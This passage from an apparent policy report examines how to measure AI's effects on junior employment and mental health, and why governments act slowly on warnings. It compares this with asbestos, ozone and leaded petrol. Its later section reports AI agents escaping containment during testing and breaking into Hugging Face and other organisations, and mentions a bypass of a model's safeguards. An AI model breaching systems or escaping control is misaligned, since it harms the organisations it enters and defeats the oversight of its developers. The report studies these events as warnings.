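4. Firms hire fewer trainees.
5. The courts run short of experienced advocates.

The clients' refusal could be a good canary because it would affect firms of every size and might also lower fees and put students off law school. To draw this graph, the organisers would have to interview insurers, clients and trainees as well as computer scientists. They could still get the order wrong, or miss a firm that stops hiring merely because it expects AI to improve. The method also gives no warning of a change that nobody has thought of.

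Only the first step is a capability that an AI testing institute could detect. Evidence of the others would be in insurance policies, billing rules and recruitment records, most of which are private.

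## Measuring AI's effects on society as they happen

Payroll records are also private, but the American company ADP lets economists study them. ADP processes pay for firms that employ over 26 million people, and its files list each worker's employer, age, job and pay every month. Researchers can use such files to track the hiring of junior workers almost as it happens. It is harder to tell whether AI caused any drop in hiring, because payroll files don't show why a firm left a post empty.

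### Isolating AI's effect

Economists usually start by scoring each occupation for how much of its work AI could do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known score from the US Labor Department's lists of each occupation's tasks. They had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. In the usual version, a task counts fully if the model alone could save that much time and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks, 8 of which count fully and 6 half, scores (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55.

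Such a score measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it, and it applies to a whole occupation. Lawyers score relatively low among jobs that people can do from home, which may be accurate for a partner who argues in court but not for a trainee who drafts contracts. Results can also depend on which score is used. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study by two economists at the Economic Innovation Group, who tried five scores. Three showed no detectable difference in unemployment for exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

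The next step is to find a comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and followed between 3.5 and 5 million ADP employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore:

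1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

There were 19 per cent fewer young workers in exposed jobs than there would have been if their numbers had kept pace with those of their peers. Older workers in the same occupations are a second comparison group. A general slump in demand for software or customer service should have affected them too, but they show no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent across all ages, so the total hid the shortfall among young workers, as in the earlier example of observability.

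Firms mostly shrank these jobs by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a rising rate.

### Rival causes

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether either explained the decline. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, they still found a decline of 18 percentage points for the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. To check the effect of technology hiring, they left out computer occupations, which made almost no difference.

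Pandemic hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. In 2020, young people's jobs in AI-exposed occupations gained an unusual 13 points on those in the least exposed occupations, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain. But the gap had returned to its old level by late 2022, and the decline continued after that, which a return to normal hiring would not explain.

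Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent college graduates, so comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones largely means comparing graduates with everyone else. The adjustment halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is no longer clearly different from zero. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, has hurt graduates. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

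The best evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment comes from how workers use it. Employment of the young has fallen where workers mostly hand tasks over to AI, but there is no such pattern where they mostly work alongside it. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. AI is therefore probably one of the causes, but it could account for half of the 19 per cent or less.

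The study's new figure of 19 per cent is not directly comparable with the headline declines of 13 and 16 per cent in earlier versions, which used a different measure, adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the current measure, the shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent this June.

### Why other studies find less, or more

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. Its researchers measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing, using a dissimilarity index:

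Index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of the change in each one's share of workers (ignoring plus and minus signs)

If clerks fall from 10 to 8 per cent of workers and carers rise from 5 to 7, the index of occupational change is 2 points. Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the index moved only about one point faster than in the early years of the internet, and the faster change had begun before the release, according to Aigazine, a technology site. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports much the same result from a reading this June.

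Both results can be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall in their jobs in those groups is at most 0.6 per cent of all employment, which would add about 0.6 points to Yale's index. A change that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the job market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no economy-wide displacement.

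The largest number comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US. The report extends the 2005–19 growth of white-collar employment to the present and gets about 33.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the actual figure is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for less than half of the 1.5 million gap, and the rest is projected growth that did not happen.

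This method uses only the past as a comparison group. If the old trend overstated growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, the gap would disappear. The report mentions interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Over-hiring can explain a fall back to the old path, but it can hardly explain a fall so far below it. The report has better evidence on entry-level jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June, while across the broader economy it barely moved.

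*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. AI companies have no obvious interest in exaggerating the job losses they cause, although a group that funds retraining needs such losses to justify its work.

Two studies of new graduates from September 2026 seem to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Including people who said they wanted a job but whom the official definition leaves out made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant rise either. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that graduates in the most exposed subjects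 started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries. An unemployment rate does not capture such moves, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop still counts as employed.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
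| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall | Jobs at small firms and others outside the sample |
| Yale Budget Lab | National household survey | Occupational mix now and in earlier technological shifts | No link with AI exposure | Changes within small groups |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | National employment | White-collar jobs and their 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million jobs missing | Other reasons for the trend to bend |
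| *Graduating into Disruption* | Census Bureau research | Graduates by subject's exposure | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% | Young people without degrees |
| Fairlie and Wu | National household survey, summer 2026 | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment | Graduates in worse jobs |

### What data would decide

ADP's data cover only part of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures with the American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, which is compatible with no gap. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources showed similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. They disagreed mostly in education, health and public administration, where exposed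 young workers did better than the rest in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the disagreement. Young people whom ADP's larger clients no longer hire may also be finding similar jobs elsewhere, in which case the national loss would be much smaller than 19 per cent.

Researchers could settle that question with monthly records of every job in the country, including each worker's age and occupation. To establish the cause, they would also need to know which firms use AI, what they use it for, and when they started. ADP removes its clients' names from its data, so nobody can match its payroll records with evidence of what each firm has bought.

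In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about chatbots and linked their answers to national registers of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found essentially no effect on either. This is strong evidence about people who already had jobs in 2024, when AI was much weaker, but poor evidence about people whom firms never hired. Even perfect records would leave some doubt about AI's effect, because firms that adopt it early may have been planning to grow or shrink anyway.

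### Official statistics

The monthly American household survey covers about 60,000 homes and publishes results within weeks, but its sample is small for measuring AI's effects on particular groups. Suppose a month's interviews include 1,500 recent graduates, of whom 8 per cent are unemployed. The margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so a rise to 9 per cent could be chance. There would be far too few graduates of any one subject to study them separately.

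Larger sources are slower or leave out something important. The American Community Survey reports once a year. The government's main survey of occupations pools three years of answers, which smooths out sudden changes. Unemployment insurance records cover nearly every private job, but most states do not collect the worker's occupation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims for unemployment benefits to follow AI-related job loss, and finds tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates. But most of the change in the ADP data comes from people not getting a first job, and they usually cannot claim benefits.

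Occupation codes also go out of date. The American list dates from 2018, and statisticians plan the next revision for 2028. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were of kinds that first appeared after 1945. If AI creates new work, government statisticians will probably classify it under old headings for years.

Fewer people answer the surveys, too. About 90 per cent of households responded to the American survey in 2013, but under 70 per cent did in 2025. The response rate for Britain's equivalent fell below 20 per cent in 2023, and the statistics office suspended its usual estimates. Weighting can correct for missing young people, but only if those who answer resemble those who don't. A 23-year-old who has just moved home after a failed job search may be unusually hard to reach.

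During the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, interviewers did not collect data for the October household survey, so that month has no official unemployment rate. This is the first gap since the series began in 1948. Employers could look up their October payrolls afterwards, so there is still a count of jobs for that month.

Although ADP's records continued through the shutdown, private data is not a reliable substitute for official statistics. ADP shared payroll data with the Federal Reserve for years but stopped in 2025, according to press reports. A government that relies on a company's goodwill can lose access to such data without any change in the law. ADP also adjusts its national estimates to official counts, so its figures would get worse if the official ones did.

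Governments have started asking about AI directly. Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked about it in a business survey that it runs every two weeks. The question first covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 the Bureau widened it to any business function, so a firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts could now say yes. The share answering yes jumped from roughly 10 to 17 per cent. The newer question is better, but a chart that combines answers to both will show a surge in adoption that is only the result of the new wording. The survey also doesn't collect workers' ages, so it can't show whether the firms that use AI are hiring fewer juniors.

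### What only the companies can see

An AI company has a record of what people asked its models to do. Anthropic has published summaries of its own record, the Economic Index, since February 2025. It makes them roughly as follows:

1. It samples conversations with its model, Claude.
2. Claude matches each one to a task on the Labor Department's list.
3. Claude also classifies whether the user was handing the task over or working through it with the model.
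4. The company drops tasks with too few conversations and publishes shares for the rest.

The early releases covered only the consumer app. Later ones include use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software, where more of the automation probably happens. Outsiders can download the shares and compare them with employment data, which is how Brynjolfsson and colleagues could distinguish handing tasks to AI from working alongside it. But outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether Claude classified them correctly. The index also covers only one company's customers, so a share could fall because programmers switched to a competitor, with no change in how anyone works.

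*Labor market impacts of AI*, by Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), scores jobs' exposure to AI by combining the index with estimates of what models could do. A job scores higher if people use AI for its tasks at work, and higher still if they automate those tasks. They found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Hiring of young workers had fallen by 14 per cent in relative terms, a result they call barely significant.

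*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used the same company's usage data but reached different results. It found that real wage growth in exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, while employment did not change. The employment result is compatible with the ADP study, which also found little change across all ages combined. The pay result is harder to reconcile, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. They had no data on bonuses or overtime, but bonuses are unlikely to explain the difference, since Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth among the lowest earners and not among the top earners, for whom bonuses matter most.

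OpenAI's researchers published a comparable study in September 2025, based on about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Work accounted for 47 per cent of messages in June 2024 and 27 per cent a year later. Government surveys of firms would have missed most of the growth in ChatGPT use over that year, because it came from people using it outside work.

Company records matter most for measuring effects on private life. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. OpenAI wrote its definitions with help from clinicians and used automated classifiers to find the conversations. It warned that such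 rare events are hard to count and that its estimates might change considerably.

That warning matters because if a classifier wrongly flagged 5 users in every 10,000, false alarms would make up 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07 per cent. Even a correct count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because any service with 800 million users will have many who had already made suicide plans. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made one in the past year.

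To learn whether chatbots worsen people's mental health, researchers would need at least the same rates over time, by age and by model, and some knowledge of what later happened to the users. OpenAI released neither the conversations nor the classifiers behind its estimate, so outsiders could check little more than the multiplication. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose use of chatbots seemed to have aggravated their illness. Their count is probably low, since doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots.

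### The privacy objection

Officials or researchers could answer many of these questions by reading the conversations, but letting them do so would be dangerous. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and employers. A labour ministry that could search the logs for signs of lost work could also search them for union organisers. Users who suspected this would stop confiding in the chatbot, which would make the data worse and leave some of them with nobody to tell.

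Companies reply that they can study how people use AI without anyone reading users' messages. In OpenAI's usage study, software classified the messages and no researcher saw them. To compare occupations, the team linked some accounts to employment data inside a secure system, which released results only for groups of at least 100 users. A labour ministry could query such a system without holding the records.

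Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. The system adds random noise to each published count, so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. Removing that person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is an adjustable setting. If each person adds at most one to a count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the standard deviation is about 14. Noise of that size would barely affect a count of 12,000 paralegals but would, as intended, make a count of 9 in a small town useless.

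The protection weakens with repetition. Fifty-two weekly counts at ε = 0.1 add up to a yearly ε of 5.2, and the corresponding factor is about 180. A ministry that wants a weekly series has to accept more noise or less privacy. Rules about who may query the data are also needed, because a government could use even a perfectly anonymous table to identify the most discontented towns. For employment, at least, monthly figures by occupation and age group would be enough, and they reveal much less than the tax records governments already hold.

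### Incident databases, platform data and layoff notices

Governments and researchers also have sources that don't depend on AI companies volunteering information. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which takes reports from anyone and has editors who group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that automatically scans the world's news for AI incidents. The monitor covers more, but the database's editors can catch mistakes that software would miss.

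Both depend heavily on the press. A rise in the count may mean more harm or more journalists writing about AI, and harms in countries with few reporters hardly appear. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, while OpenAI estimated that over a million people had suicidal conversations with ChatGPT in one week. Most of those conversations were probably not incidents in the database's sense, but the contrast suggests that little of what happens between people and chatbots reaches a newspaper. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format, which will make incidents easier to compare but will not reveal the ones that nobody notices.

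European law goes further for online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. Detailed rules for this access took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, show that they are independent of commercial interests and explain how they will protect the data. The regulator then sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes if it lacks the data or if access would expose trade secrets.

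The Commission has begun to enforce a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that are already public. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. The article is harder to use for AI because it applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. In autumn 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold of 45 million, and the Commission began examining whether to designate it. Designation would let researchers study how the service affects its users, but not how employers use AI.

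Some lawmakers want to ask employers whether AI contributed to their job cuts. Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box to tick if automation is among the reasons. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the first months, and none ticked the box. Yet American companies publicly blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. An employer may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising and tell the state that business is slow. Both statements can be sincere, since large layoffs rarely have only one reason.

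In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on jobs to the Labor Department every quarter. Besides layoffs, employers would have to report the positions they decided not to fill because of AI, which is where the ADP data suggest the change is happening. But a law firm that hires 12 trainees instead of 20 has no record of the 8 it didn't hire, and no one outside the firm can check why it hired fewer. The department would do better to require the number of trainees hired, which the firm knows exactly, and leave the explanation to people who can compare it with other firms.

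## Why warnings often do not lead to action

Suppose a labour ministry gets an exact count of trainees every quarter, and one quarter the count drops. Before the drop leads to any change, somebody has to notice it, believe it is more than a bad year, pass the news to people with authority, get it priority over other business, and act. Better measurement mainly helps with noticing and believing.

If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about a third of warnings would lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If noticing never failed, that share would rise only to 41 per cent. If ministers acted on one in five of the warnings they gave priority to, improving the earlier steps could not raise the share above 20 per cent. In practice, the steps are not independent, because a minister who would rather not act can also discourage officials from looking.

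The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how governments handled warnings about hazards to health and nature. The best-known case in the first volume, published in 2001, is asbestos.

### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, traces the British case back to Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and that a medical inspector had seen jagged, glass-like particles in it under a microscope. Nobody refuted her report or followed it up.

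| Year | What people learned | What British authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Deane reports injuries from the dust | Nothing |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among textile workers | An inquiry leaves asbestos off the list of industrial diseases |
| 1930 | A government study finds lung scarring in 66% of workers with 20 years' service | Dust rules for factories in 1931, but not for people who use asbestos products |
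| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected lung cancer risk in long-serving workers | No compensation for lung cancer for another 30 years |
| 1960 | South African doctors link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months' exposure | New limits in 1969, which take no account of cancer |
| 1982 | A television documentary follows a woman of 47 with mesothelioma | Licensing and tighter limits in 1984 |
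| 1998 | – | A ban on all asbestos, in force from 1999 |

The early warnings failed at the second step, belief. Montague Murray, a London doctor, told the 1906 inquiry about a patient who said that the other nine people in his workroom had all died at about thirty, but nobody checked the story. Murray also said that factories were now doing more to control dust, so the disease was less likely to occur, which may have reassured the committee.

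Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually getting cleaner in the meantime. Any study of sick workers therefore measured the effects of older, dustier conditions, and for decades companies could reply that current conditions were safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another twenty years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI companies can make a similar reply, because every study of AI's effect on jobs describes models that have since gone out of date. However, the effects of newer models are probably larger.

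Survivors also gave a misleading picture of the danger. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came back for the annual party. The people who could have proved the harm were too ill to attend or had died.

Some warnings stalled because of who gave them or whom they offended. Turner Brothers commissioned Doll's study and then tried to suppress it. Other warnings led to laws that were rarely enforced. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the asbestos dust rules between 1931 and 1968.

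The Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993, although most experts accepted by 1965 that it caused mesothelioma. A study for Greenpeace, which campaigns on such issues, estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims.

### The ozone layer: thirteen years

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had marked them as probable errors, and researchers were still checking them when the British team published.

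Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. At first it required them only to halve CFC production. But it also committed them to regular scientific reviews, and they tightened the limits so quickly that rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica about 25 years later.

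Ozone depletion was an easier problem politically. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, fought regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it had reason to think it could sell substitutes. The expected harm included skin cancer among voters in rich countries, whereas asbestos had mostly killed factory workers and builders. The ozone case shows that governments can act on incomplete evidence, but it gives less reason to expect them to act when the producers who would lose money are powerful and have no substitute to sell.

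### How many alarms were false?

Histories of ignored warnings that turned out to be right cannot show how often warnings are right. Boettiger and Hastings found the same problem in studies of collapsed ecosystems. The agency looked for unnecessary precautions to include in the 2001 volume but found no case strong enough, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. One candidate for later study was the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000.

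*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the 2013 volume, examined 88 cases in which someone had alleged that a government regulated a risk that was not real. Critics of regulation had called such cases "environmental hoaxes" and "eco-myths", as Irish Environment recounts. Only four of the 88 turned out to be false alarms. In a passage that The Nature Institute quotes, the agency concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

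Hansen and Tickner named the four false alarms in an earlier paper on the same 88 cases: a corn disease, the sweetener saccharin, the American swine flu scare of 1976, and food irradiation as a danger to consumers. The Danish parliament rejected food irradiation in 1989 after hearing from its citizens' panel, so a careful public process can also produce a false alarm.

The result is a good answer to critics who say that regulators constantly overreact, since most of the critics' own examples fail. But the 88 cases are a list of complaints, so four out of 88 is the share of complaints that held up, not the share of warnings that were false. To find that share, researchers would need to list every warning on some subject, including forgotten ones.

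The number of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. Hansen and Tickner did not count a case as a false alarm if the science was still unsettled or if no government had acted on the alarm. Both choices are defensible, but they lower the count. A risk can also be real but too small to justify the rules against it.

False alarms do harm as well. In 1976 the American government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a paralysing nerve disorder. Some people who remembered this were probably harder to convince when the next warning came.

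### Do governments lack knowledge or will?

Much of this history fits a simpler explanation, that institutions often know enough to act but interests and incentives stop them. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. Workers needed their jobs, so they sometimes sided with their employers. Politicians would have had to impose the costs of a ban immediately to prevent deaths thirty years later.

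The number of people on each side matters as well. Suppose a rule would cost ten firms £10 million each and save a million people £200 each. The country would gain £100 million overall, but each firm would have good reason to hire a lobbyist, and hardly anyone would write a letter to save £200.

Firms can also use their money to keep a government ignorant. Leaded petrol is an example. General Motors began selling it in 1923, and in October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after accidents early in production at a New Jersey refinery. Public health experts warned that exhaust would slowly poison whole cities. A government committee studied a few hundred drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for further publicly funded research, but Congress never provided the money. For the next forty years the companies that made and sold the additive paid for most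 of the American research on its safety. Robert Kehoe, who led that research, argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold.

An official who said in 1950 that there was no evidence that leaded petrol harmed the public would have been telling the truth, more or less, because the people paying for the research had little reason to find any. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist whom the lead industry did not control, calculated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. The US government began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Tobacco companies used research funding in much the same way, but on purpose, and one of their executives wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product".

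It can therefore be hard to tell whether people fail to act because they lack knowledge or because they lack will, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If ignorance is the obstacle, new evidence should bring action even when the same people still stand to lose. This happened in Britain in 1931, when asbestos dust rules followed the first proper health study by about a year. If interests are the obstacle, action should come when costs or politics change, with or without new evidence. In 1979 a British inquiry recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. The government carried out the inquiry's recommendations only after the 1982 documentary. Doll, who had established the cancer risk, criticised the documentary as emotional and unscientific.

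Institutions with similar evidence have responded differently. Germany began compensating workers for asbestos lung cancer in 1943, about forty years before Britain. American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, a year after Britain's Factory Department had found too little evidence to justify further action. Unlike the department, the insurers stood to lose money if they underestimated the danger.

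When officials could easily check a warning and don't, that is another sign that they lack the will to act. Deane had described the mortality statistics that would settle the question, but nobody collected them. By this standard, a labour ministry that holds monthly figures on junior hiring and ignores them lacks will, and one that could easily order such figures but never does may lack it too.

### The warnings of 2026

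In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month and later published a detailed report, so public bodies did not have to discover it or argue about whether it was real.

The first responses took days. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). A bill introduced in the House that day would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

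In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it posed an imminent risk to their states, according to City & State PA (2026). They told the company to preserve its records, protect staff who report wrongdoing, and stop such tests until it could show they were safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, mostly from Republican states.

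Congress's inquiries began in September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. On the day Hawley set that deadline, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) notes that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it. Congress did little in response, which is a reason to be sceptical about what would follow the inquiries.

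The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that had entered three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing.

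Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the July break-in under the Act but that companies may not have to report future incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and the law does not make fully clear how serious an incident must be before companies must report it.

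California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. Smalley (2026) describes the case in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with little more than public material. OpenAI replies that it has published two reports, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI company has the same problem. The suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices and the old legal doctrine of public nuisance.

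None of these responses alone forced OpenAI to change how it tests models. The warning passed the first four steps within weeks, then slowed at the fifth.

A month before the break-in, the US government had acted much faster on two AI models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5.21 pm that Friday, the company received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*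 (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the order.

The government acted quickly, but its order was not necessarily right. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known things it left out of the letter. Still, the company's request for a legal process with clear grounds was reasonable.

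The better-documented event got the slower response. In June the government had a legal power it could use immediately against one company, which could switch its models off. June was also more urgent, because the two models were in use, whereas the break-in was over by the time the public heard of it. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a slow social change looks even harder to act on. The shortfall of young workers in AI-exposed jobs grew between last summer and this one, and the American responses so far include a box on New York's layoff form and a bill to make employers report. No single company is responsible for the shortfall, and it did not begin on any particular day, so a department could not respond by sending one company an order.

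### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a threshold, agreed in advance, that obliges a named body to act once a measurement crosses it. It addresses a lack of will more than a lack of knowledge. In the 1980s American supervisors knew that many savings banks were insolvent but let them stay open, which made the eventual losses larger. A 1991 law removed much of that discretion by requiring regulators to impose increasingly strict limits on a bank as its capital falls through a series of levels. Once the bank's equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the regulator must normally put it into receivership within 90 days.

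American unemployment insurance also has triggers, so benefits can be extended during a recession without a new law. Under the usual rule, a state's jobless workers can get up to 13 more weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers who are claiming averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

A trigger for responding to AI's effect on junior jobs could have two stages, so that a false alarm at the first stage would do little harm.

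| Element | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs, relative to their peers in other jobs | The same |
| Threshold | 10% below a fixed base month, for three months | 20% below it, for six months |
| Responsible body | Statistics office | Labour ministry |
| Action | Survey employers and publish the findings within 90 days | Pay part of the wages of new junior staff |
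| Expiry | When the survey is out | After two years, unless parliament renews it |

With ADP payroll data measured from November 2022, the first stage would have begun by July 2025, and the second would have been one point away this June. But it is easy to pick thresholds that work on data one has already seen. The choice of data matters even more. The government's large yearly survey showed a much smaller gap than the ADP data, so a trigger based on the survey might never have gone off. Officials would have to resolve this discrepancy before writing the rule, which would be useful in itself.

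Firms and governments would also try to game the trigger. If the shortfall were 19 per cent and a subsidy began at 20, firms would have good reason to delay hiring juniors for a few months, and if enough of them did, the shortfall would reach 20. A government short of money might try to avoid paying the subsidy by counting fewer occupations as exposed. An independent statistics office could prevent this, but it could not stop firms from delaying. Extending the subsidy to juniors hired shortly before the trigger would reduce the incentive to wait.

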